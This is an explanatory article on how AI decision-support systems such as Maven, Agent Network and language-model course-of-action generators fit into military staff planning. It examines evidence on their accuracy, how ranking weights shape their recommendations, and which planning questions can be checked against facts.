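# AI decision support in military planning: answers, opinions and accountability

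## Military planning and the AI systems that support it

AI decision support in military planning is the use of software to help a headquarters understand its situation, judge what may happen next and choose what to do. A decision-support system is any software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who makes the decision. Autonomous weapons differ because they select and attack targets without further human action. Headquarters have long used computers for calculations such as fuel consumption and flight times. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are newer and can summarise intelligence reports, draft orders and propose whole plans in ordinary prose.

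### Commander and staff

A commander is an officer who has authority over a military force and answers for what it does. The commander's staff is divided into sections that each cover one field, such as intelligence, operations or logistics. Staff officers gather information, give advice, draft orders and check that the plans of different units fit together. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) attribute this division of work to the limits of one person's attention, since no commander can take in everything about the enemy, friendly units, terrain and supplies while new decisions keep arriving. Much of the daily work is more routine. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to list charts, papers, briefings and coordination between offices, and thinks the job has hardly changed since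 1956.

Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. The logistics estimate covers stocks of fuel and ammunition and whether they will support both the current operation and the next one. Army doctrine calls for facts and assumptions in the estimate, along with conclusions and recommendations and their risks, but staffs often stop at the facts. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), written by four people who train or study Army headquarters, says commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need to decide because the staff has shown them raw numbers. It compares the staff's task to addition. If the facts are 2, 4 and 3, the staff should give the commander the 9 and keep the working ready for anyone who wants to check it. The comparison works for fuel, but much less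 well for whether the enemy will counter-attack, because two competent intelligence officers can read the same reports and reach different conclusions.

Commanders, rather than their staff, write the commander's intent, a short part of the plan that states the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), which defines the term, tells commanders to prepare the intent personally, keep it to about a paragraph, and make it memorable for soldiers two levels down. When the plan breaks down, subordinates who know the operation's purpose can act without waiting for new orders. The manual cites Field Marshal William Slim, who recalled that during the Second World War other people wrote his operation orders, but he drafted the intention himself.

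### The seven steps

The US Army's method for turning a mission into a plan is the military decision-making process. Its seven steps appear in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, and the sequence still holds:

1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from a higher headquarters, or the commander anticipates one. The staff collects maps, documents and up-to-date running estimates and works out how much time it has.
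2. **Mission analysis.** The staff establishes what the order requires, what forces it has, what it knows and what it must assume about the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population. The commander makes a separate analysis, which helps in judging the staff's. This step also yields the commander's intent and the criteria for judging plans later.
3. **Course of action development.** A course of action is one possible plan for carrying out the mission, which the staff develops for the commander to compare with others. Each must be feasible, acceptable in cost and risk, suited to the commander's intent, clearly different from the rest, and complete.
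4. **Course of action analysis, or war-gaming.** The staff plays each plan through its critical events: a move, the enemy's reaction, the counter-move.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the surviving plans against the criteria.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks one, changes it or rejects them all.
7. **Orders production.** The staff turns the choice into an order and passes it to the units.

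Much of military planning is calculation. The handbook gives minimum force ratios, drawn from history, for different kinds of fight, and a usual range of 20 to 25 security personnel per 1,000 residents for counter-insurgency. Planners then have to adjust the ratios for morale and training without a table to guide them. The war game also requires a view of how the enemy will react, though the handbook acknowledges at the outset that planning cannot predict exactly how enemies will behave. The handbook tells staff officers not to defend a plan because they wrote it, let their sense of what the commander wants affect the game, or develop one good plan and several throwaways. These rules are plainly meant to restrain the opinions that get into the process.

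Kuczynski (2023), introducing a newer handbook in *Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that the process needs an involved commander and a practised staff, and that the handbook aims to reverse negative trends in Army exercises. This reliance on people is part of the appeal of software, because a program might complete in minutes the steps that a tired staff skips.

### Four jobs for software

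A decision-support system may do any of four jobs: describe the present, make predictions, propose options, and rank those options. Descriptions, such as where units are, which vehicles stand in a field, or how much ammunition is left, feed the running estimates in the planning process. Predictions, such as when a convoy will arrive or what an enemy will do next, feed the war game. Proposing and ranking options are part of developing and comparing courses of action.

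Describing, predicting, proposing and ranking go wrong in different ways. An analyst can often catch a false description by looking again. A prediction can't be checked until events unfold, and some predictions are much better supported than others. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct observations are missing. A proposal is neither true nor false. It can fail the staff's tests, but the more serious problem may be that a better option was never proposed. A ranking depends on the weight given to each goal, so a system that prioritizes speed and one that prioritizes casualties can rank the same plans differently even when they use the same facts.

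Older software mostly did one of these jobs at a time. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a score. Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, and a person can check its label against the image. A language model is trained on web pages, books and computer code to predict the next fragment of text, then tuned to answer questions and carry out tasks. It has no fixed list of replies. It composes each one fragment by fragment, often with some chance in the selection, so the same question can get different replies. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), Johansson and Riihonen questioned Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but when they repeated a conversation on another day, its list of military documents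 worth summarising had changed for no apparent reason.

A single reply from a language model may state where the enemy is, forecast a withdrawal, set out three courses of action and recommend the second, all in the same tone. Army students have already handed some of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Command and General Staff College in which two students with AI agents produced running estimates and other parts of a mission analysis alongside a conventional student staff of 14.

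### What is in service in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the main American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir is the prime software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a map that combines many sources, 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, an algorithm recommends and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it, which the user can compare by time, distance and fuel. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and a user picks the asset and orders the strike.

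That was a system for finding things and matching weapons to them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models added since then can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in Maven, but a dispute over terms of use later made its future there uncertain.

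All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In the article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the department is extending it to supply, force readiness and budgets. Reports put the number of users above 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 for 2026 is only an extrapolation from Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. Under a memorandum of 9 March 2026, reported by DefenseScoop (2026), Maven is to become a formal programme of record, with steadier funding, by the end of the fiscal year.

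In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war of 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets in a day. These figures measure labour and speed, not whether commanders chose the right objectives.

NATO has its own version. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, reports that the alliance declared it fully operational in August 2026, after tests across Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. About 550 people used it at the Joint Warfare Centre, where headquarters trained with it to improve their picture of events and make decisions faster.

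Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, affects commanders' choices more directly. The release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists the Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners. The system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also lists operational planning among its uses, and Fudan University's summary of the Pentagon's January strategy includes campaign planning. According to the release, Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This limits the software's role but still leaves it a large influence, because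 a commander with only seconds to decide will probably choose among the options on the screen.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's web portal for commercial language models, has far more potential users and a less specific purpose. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than a million personnel were using it by February 2026. At the end of August the department added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez), the Pentagon's own news report, describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy and logistics, with capacity for more than three million people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all of them to use AI every day and to treat it as a "teammate". Lopez's report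 prescribes no particular human check on the output. In practice, the check is whichever officer reads the draft before sending it on, and how closely that officer reads depends on habit and time.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is at an earlier stage. It is meant to give a division's staff sections one shared body of data in place of separate programs for maps, artillery, intelligence and supply. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have worked with prototypes from industry teams led by Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The system mostly describes the situation to support commanders, who make the decisions. A planning model would also need this kind of shared data.

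Ukraine's forces plan with Delta, a digital map that pools drone video, satellite images and reports from troops, and the defence ministry has added software that picks out vehicles in video. Here too the AI mainly describes the battlefield, and officers decide what to do. Much less is public about China. Chinese military writers have called for years for "intelligentised" command, and in 2024 researchers at the National Defence University described a virtual commander for computer war games. Such writing is evidence of what Chinese officers are trying to build, but only weak evidence of what their headquarters use.

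### What kind of thing is the answer?

Official descriptions disagree about what these systems produce. Stanley speaks of "better decisions faster", as if the software could deliver good decisions. Lopez, announcing the additional models on GenAI.mil, writes that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". A commander would treat an opinion differently from a result, and would want to know whose opinion it was.

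Suppose a staff officer asks a model how much fuel a brigade needs to reach a river, and then whether the enemy will defend the far bank. The model answers both questions within seconds, in fluent paragraphs that include reasons. The officer can check the first answer against consumption tables. According to CSET, questions like the second carry uncertainty that nobody can fully remove. Experienced officers with the same reports might well disagree about the answer, but the model gives only one. The officer cannot tell from the wording alone whether that answer is a finding from the evidence, a forecast backed by some record of success, or a blend of what many people have written about armies defending rivers.

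## How AI systems produce courses of action, and how good the results are

To produce courses of action, researchers and armed forces build systems that combine a language model with software that supplies documents and maps, then checks, simulates and scores the model's output. The sequence roughly follows the Army's planning steps. At nearly every step, someone has to make a choice that a commander won't see in the finished options.

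### What goes in

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built on GPT-4 Turbo at the US Army's research laboratory. The researchers put everything the model needed into its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant and gave it a mission to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize a point on the far side. It listed the coordinates of four bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides. It also included three short passages of doctrine naming the forms of manoeuvre, the main offensive tasks and the basic kinds of defence. For a second version, the researchers added a satellite image with the forces drawn on it.

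A real headquarters has far more documents than this, so developers often keep orders, manuals and reports in a database and add a retrieval step, in which software finds the passages relevant to a request and gives them to the model. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes how faculty converted orders, running estimates and doctrine manuals into structured records so that a model could play a corps headquarters for 61 students. They also fed the model's own summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. The instructor considers this the most significant discovery of the exercise. However, reusing the summaries can also turn the model's early guesses into sources for its later answers.

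*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. The researchers, who work for South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the country's defence research agency, have not built or tested it. A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the tasks, purpose and constraints. Other models would turn images, video, speech and weather data into a continuously updated map. The researchers want the greatest precision in this stage, mission analysis, because a mistake here carries over into every plan that follows.

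Their method for placing the enemy on the map shows how much of the input data can be inference. The software starts from a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges a force, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind the hills. It fits the template to the terrain and adds the units that sensors have found. A generative model then estimates where the remaining units are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the planning model also receives the distinction. If both kinds become rows in a list of coordinates, like the one in COA-GPT's prompt, the model has no basis for treating a presumed artillery battery differently from one that a drone has photographed.

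### Candidates and hard limits

COA-GPT generated each course of action in a few seconds, as structured text containing a name, one command for every friendly unit, and an overview with arguments that the plan passed the usual staff tests, such as feasibility. The same model wrote the plan and the overview, so the overview was not an independent check.

Park and colleagues illustrate how AI could generate courses of action (CoA) with the example of a battalion that has to secure a hill and a road against about three enemy companies. They think that current AI, given good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, can "generate all possible CoA options". This can hardly be literally true, even for a battalion, because every change of route, timing or grouping makes another plan. Any usable system shows the commander only a few plans, and choosing those few is already part of the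 decision.

A language model can easily write a plan that reads well but can't be carried out. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a working research system from Zhengzhou University in China, which plans air attacks on a defended command centre. One software agent proposes routes. A second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third writes a timetable of actions for bombers and fighters. A validator built from fixed rules then checks that the timetable stays within limits such as ammunition and has no timing conflicts. If the plan breaks a rule, the validator reports the violation to the planning agent, which repairs that part.

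Checking the plan against written rules is the most dependable stage of the process, because the checks have definite answers, such as whether an aircraft has enough missiles. In simulation, the full set of agents succeeded in 86% of runs and lost an average of 1.33 aircraft, while a single model that wrote the plan in one go succeeded in 72% and lost an average of 2.28. But the rules can only catch problems that someone thought to write a rule for, and they don't cover whether the command centre was worth attacking.

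### The enemy inside the simulation

Surviving candidates go into a simulation, the software counterpart of the staff's war game. Goecks and Waytowich used the commercial computer game StarCraft II, modified so that its units represented tanks, infantry and aircraft. The enemy's behavior was simple. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired on whatever came into range, while its aircraft flew a set patrol.

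A plan's score can depend heavily on the enemy it is tested against. Huang and colleagues ran seven plans against three versions of the defender. One plan succeeded in 62% of runs against the basic version, 90% against a version that used a conventionally trained model to predict the attackers' movements, and 53% against a version whose training gave extra weight to bombers. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an artificial benchmark from the company Anote AI. By the company's figures, the friendly side won 92% of simulated fights when the enemy considered a single response, and 82% when it could pick the best of eight.

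Park and colleagues would test friendly plans against the enemy's most likely course of action, which their system would also have to predict. The success probability given for a plan would therefore depend on that prediction.

### Who sets the weights

To rank plans, software has to combine several outcomes into one number, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. COA-GPT's scoring rule gave a side 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and took away 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. Under this rule, losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit leaves the score unchanged, and a crossing makes up for a loss. A commander with no reserves would weigh these outcomes differently, as would one whose purpose was to hold the enemy in place. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns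 that systems that pursue only enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of attrition warfare.

Later systems use more elaborate formulas with the same gap. Huang and colleagues start with the success rate, then subtract a weighted cost and a weighted measure of how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. The cost combines lost aircraft and spent ammunition, each with its own weight. Someone has to choose five numbers before the software can rank anything.

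Vidra and colleagues use a simpler formula that is easy to work through by hand:

score = (weight of effect × effect) − (weight of cost × cost) − (weight of risk × risk)

The default weights are 0.5 for effect, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for risk. In a hypothetical example, a brigade has two plans for crossing a river. It can rush the nearest bridge tonight, which has a greater expected effect but more risk, or cross upstream at dawn. Both plans have the same cost.

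| Plan | Effect | Cost | Risk | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest bridge, tonight | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.17** | 0.00 |
| Upstream, at dawn | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | **0.03** |

With the default weights, the night attack ranks first. Moving a tenth of the total weight from effect to risk puts the dawn crossing first, even though the information about the enemy, the river and the brigade is unchanged. The night attack is 0.3 better on effect and 0.5 worse on risk, so it leads only while the weight on risk is less than three-fifths of the weight on effect. That ratio expresses how much danger the commander will accept for a better result, and neither arithmetic nor doctrine determines it. A programmer has set it if the commander hasn't.

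Reversals of this kind may not be rare. When Vidra and colleagues selected the enemy's response partly by its fit with Army doctrine, rather than by quality score alone, the selection changed in 56% of 50 scenarios. They tested simple programs choosing among random plans in made-up scenarios, not language models, so the percentage has no direct military meaning. They also report that, because of a bug, a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans. A test of sensitivity to framing therefore returned zero, which a user could easily have mistaken for a sign of robust planning.

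In a more realistic comparison, Huang and colleagues had a language model, human experts and the simulation each rank the same seven plans. The language model ranked one plan fourth that looked reasonable on paper, but in simulation it ran into heavy fire and finished sixth, where the experts had also placed it. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two plans. The experts ranked a well-concealed approach first, while the simulation ranked a faster one first. Huang and colleagues conclude that expert judgment can't fully replace simulation, but these rankings only weakly support that. Only the language model misjudged the plan that ran into heavy fire, and the disagreement over the top two may only mean that the experts gave more weight to concealment than the scoring formula did.

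### Revision by people

In the last step, the plan goes back to a person. COA-GPT drew each plan as arrows on a map with a short summary, and a user could ask for changes in ordinary language. To keep the test fair, the researchers sent the same two comments every time. The first was an instruction to use both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to keep a scout at one bridge, split most of the remaining force into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery.

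After these comments, the plans scored higher on average and varied less. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's mean score, even though the expert steered the units with mouse and keyboard throughout the game and COA-GPT gave each unit only one command at the start. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, which Goecks and Waytowich attribute to its lack of control during the fight. Its ability to produce a plan in seconds was a real advance, since an earlier system trained by trial and error had needed 112,000 simulated battles before it was ready. But the second comment contained much of a battle plan, so the improvement after the comments is evidence that the model could carry out a tactical idea supplied by the researchers.

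### The Nellis sprint

The most quoted evidence that machines plan better than people comes from the US Air Force. In September 2025 it held its third Decision Advantage Sprint, DASH 3, at an unclassified Nellis Air Force Base site in downtown Las Vegas. Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought software to work with American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, and protecting a disabled ship.

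Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which the Air Force's public affairs staff published in January 2026, gives the Air Force's own figures comparing software with people. The software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the standard.

"Viable" had a limited meaning here, which Richards and Arrington explain as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Henley that the tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, the grouping of aircraft and their routes. Those requirements are demanding, and failing to meet them can kill people, but a plan that meets them all may still not be the right one.

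The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because one is for the best of several tools and the other is for typical human performance. Henley gives no validity figure for the other tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund added that people and software had received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and tables of weapons data. But the company behind the 97% result had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts beforehand, and the "under a minute" figure doesn't include that work.

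The human planners worked under harder conditions than the software. Ohlund's team deliberately took them outside their normal training, put them under pressure and gave them an hour for problems that ranged across air, sea, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for the figures that operators normally use, and people forgot or misremembered them under stress, which the software did not. This is an advantage of machines, since a real crisis would also bring unfamiliar problems and little time. Still, a better test of planning skill would give experienced staff the same cleaned-up data.

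The sprint lasted two weeks, and according to Ohlund none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, though a starting point can also bias later thinking towards it.

The previous sprint, that July, had gone less well. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the machine plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which kind of sensor suited the weather. In DASH 3 the simulation did not fully include weather, and people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so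 the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had stopped making such mistakes. DASH 3 does show that software with well-prepared data can fit aircraft, fuel and time together much faster than people can, and at least sometimes more reliably.

### A brigade that kept the planning for itself

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took almost the opposite approach at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where Army brigades fight realistic mock battles. Its officers devised the courses of action themselves but used AI heavily in the work before and after that step. Three members of its staff, Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe the exercise in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each, leaving subordinate units two-thirds of the available time for their own planning.

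When an order came down from division, an AI tool extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing. A second tool drafted the mission analysis from the documents. The officers then worked out the plan. In the twelfth hour of one cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defence for 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details and software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct Army format.

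AI also drafted timelines and the tables that coordinate units' actions, which staffs otherwise rewrite whenever the plan changes. The brigade's executive officer used it to produce awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Such questions may expose a flaw, and a poor one takes only a minute to discuss.

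The plans officer built the courses of action by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer, and the captains give two reasons for this. At this stage a headquarters decides where to mass its strength, what the reserve is for and how much risk to take. The captains argue first that these choices depend on a feel for the ground and the enemy and on what this particular commander will accept. Their second argument is that responsibility for the choices belongs to an officer and can't pass to a machine, which would apply however well the software planned. The rotation didn't test the first argument, which is about ability, because nobody asked the AI for a rival plan.

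Other Army trials point to the same conclusion. An officer named Bell, whose unit trained at the same centre in April 2026, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the tools were "not good for developing course of action", though he thought they could speed up orders and test plans before a fight. Small Wars Journal reports that the AI agents in the Command and General Staff College's mission analysis experiment sped up text-heavy work and filled gaps in expertise, but people still had to check the results for realism, handle the graphics and make the final judgments.

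The software made dangerous mistakes even when used for drafting. The brigade's section chiefs found wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines (map lines that a headquarters uses to track and coordinate an advance). They also found plausible-sounding control measures (named lines and areas that govern where units may move or fire) that did not exist in the original order. Some calculated movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a link-up. They call the problem "hidden confidence" because the false passages were as polished as the true ones.

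The section chiefs could find these errors because each could be checked against the order, the map or a calculation. The captains don't say how many errors there were or how many hours were spent looking for them, and no one can list the errors that went unnoticed. No other brigade did the same work without AI for comparison. The rotation also used unclassified networks with good connections, and the enemy wasn't trying to cut off the service.

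### Language models against officers

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis made a more formal comparison in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (January 2026). They gave ten battle scenarios to three language models and six officers: two new second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years' service and two colonels with more than 32. The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all from early 2025 and now well behind the best. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models could not rely on recalling the battles. As a check, they asked the models to identify each battle, and the models failed every time.

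Participants answered the same sequence of questions, which covered a first assessment, opening moves, an unexpected event such as a supply failure, and an analysis of the outcome. Coders compared each answer with a list of 30 facts about the scenario, without knowing whether the answer came from a person or a machine. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of a participant's assertions that were correct) with recall (the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned).

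One of the captains scored highest, at 0.893. Claude scored 0.874, o3 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 0.806, while the colonels averaged 0.879 and the second lieutenants 0.848. Everyone named the correct winner every time, so that part of the test did not distinguish between them. Claude needed about 56 seconds per scenario, while the second lieutenants took around two hours and 40 minutes. The researchers judged the officers better at reading terrain and managing resources, and Claude better at tracing how one event leads to others across military, political and legal matters.

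With only six officers and no significance tests, the gap of 0.019 between the best officer and the best model could easily be chance, as could the apparent advantage of rank. Each model answered every scenario five times in separate sessions, but the researchers scored only the fifth answer. They say they set this rule in advance because reasoning tends to settle down in later runs. However, each session started with no memory of the earlier ones, so the fifth answer should be no better than the first. Scoring the other four as well would have shown how much a model's answers vary, which matters because a military staff will probably ask only once.

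Another problem with the answer key is that some of the battles never happened. Doumanas and colleagues describe the scenarios as historical battles, but they took them from a manufacturer of miniature wargames. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not fight on the North German Plain in 1977, and Soviet troops did not advance against Yugoslav militias and NATO-backed paratroopers in 1969. The "correct" winner and turning points of an imaginary battle can only come from whoever designed or adapted the game, so a participant who matched them had reproduced that person's view of how the battle would go.

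Facts about real battles are a firmer standard, but the test still gives credit for naming what mattered in a scenario. It doesn't involve running anyone's plan in a simulation or showing it to a commander. Today's models would probably score higher, but a staff still wouldn't know from the scores whether to follow the models' plans.

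## Which planning questions have a right answer

Suppose a brigade has orders to take a bridge over a river. The enemy has surrounded a friendly battalion on the far side, and the brigade is too weak to both seize the bridge and open a road to the battalion on the same day. An enemy tank reserve waits about 40 kilometres away. The staff will ask hundreds of questions about this operation, including four that differ in whether and how anyone can check the answers.

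| Question | When can the staff check the answer? | What settles it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the fuel convoy reach the river by dawn? | Before the decision | Distance, speed and the state of the road |
| Will the enemy reserve move within three days? | Three days later | What the reserve does |
| Was this the best plan? | Never conclusively | Nothing observable, because the brigade carries out only one plan |
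| Which comes first, the bridge or the battalion? | Facts alone don't decide it | A choice by someone with authority |

### An answer before the decision

The convoy question is mostly arithmetic, and another officer can check the answer in a minute. Say 60 trucks have to drive 120 kilometres at night, at 20 kilometres an hour and 100 metres apart. The first truck needs six hours. The column is about 6 kilometres long, so the last truck arrives 18 minutes after the first. If the convoy leaves at 22:00, all of it is at the river by 04:18, before dawn at 05:30.

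Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin, who work for the US Army, explain in an article for the Modern War Institute how software can answer such questions by logical inference. Programmers record relations in a structured model, such as that a vehicle needs a driver and fuel, and that the amount of fuel depends on distance and terrain. A computer can then answer specific questions with certainty. But the model is expensive to build and hard to adapt when the relations change. Sound logic also produces false conclusions from false premises: if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, penguins can fly. In the convoy example, the doubtful premise is that the road is open, which a patrol can check.

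Even when a planning question has a right answer, a language model may not have calculated it. Pfaff (2026) warns in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that most planning assistants lack tools for calculation and geography, so they guess movement rates. The worst timing error in the 101st Airborne brigade's AI drafts would use up most of this convoy's margin.

### Scoring a forecast

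Whether the reserve moves is also a matter of fact, but the staff has to act before it finds out. Even after three days, the staff won't know whether the forecast was good. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or may just have been unlucky, since a general with a true 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten. The staff can address this problem by looking at many forecasts together. If generals win about 70% of the battles to which they gave a 70% chance, their forecasts at that level are well calibrated.

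The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (outcome − forecast)². The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who forecasts 50% every time gets 0.25.

In a hypothetical case, a staff asks on ten occasions whether an enemy reserve will move within three days. The reserve moves on two of them. On a third it looks ready to move but stays put, and on the other seven it shows no sign of moving.

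| Forecaster | Forecast on the 2 occasions when it moved | Forecast on the false alarm | Forecast on the 7 quiet occasions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Always says 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Cautious analyst | 70% | 70% | 10% | **0.074** |
| Confident analyst | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.098 |

The cautious analyst's score is (2 × 0.3² + 0.7² + 7 × 0.1²) ÷ 10, or 0.074. The confident analyst was closer to the truth on nine of the ten occasions but still scored worse, because the false alarm added 0.974 to the total before dividing by 10. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. An officer who thinks the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse 0.29 if they say 98.7%.

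If an event happens on 20% of days, a forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous day from a quiet one. This is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares their scores with the base rate, the frequency of the event in similar cases. Without that comparison, a low score can mean very little. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, someone who always rules it out scores 0.01.

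The human baseline on this measure is low. Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of over 40 NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than answering 50% to everything. They presumably put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Most of the questions concerned current facts, but officials were even more overconfident about the future. Reading for two minutes about the overconfidence of earlier groups improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

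### What "98.7% confidence" leaves out

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional crisis in which a system called ARGUS detects a drone swarm over the Baltics, reports "solution confidence: 98.7%" and recommends lethal fire. Jamming prevents the officer in charge from checking with troops on the ground. A colleague remarks that ARGUS was almost always right in training.

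The officer can't tell what the number measures. It might be how well the track matches a known type of drone, or the chance that the drones are hostile, but it isn't the chance that shooting is wise. If it is a success rate from testing, it could badly mislead the officer. Suppose ARGUS correctly labels 98.7% of attacks and 98.7% of harmless tracks, and one track in a thousand is an attack. In a thousand tracks, it would flag the attack and about 13 harmless ones, so a flagged track would have only about a 7% chance of being an attack.

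The officer would also need a record of comparable cases. A run of successes proves less than it seems to, because a system that is right only 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. Training events may also differ greatly from a first encounter under jamming. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more informative way to present such figures. A system could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases where particular indicators appeared, instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising. A commander can then ask whether that means nine cases out of ten or 900 out of a thousand.

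### Why war resists prediction

For many military questions, there will be little data. Probasco and colleagues compare war with the weather, which forecasters can predict reliably only about a week ahead, even with enormous quantities of measurements and well-understood physics. Uprisings, by contrast, number in the hundreds at most. Armies hide their most valuable and rarest capabilities, so data are scarcest where a commander most wants them. The available data are also skewed, because some adversaries conceal themselves better than others and a single busy sensor can supply a disproportionate share. Simulated data help only if the simulation is accurate, which engineers can test for a missile but hardly for a political decision.

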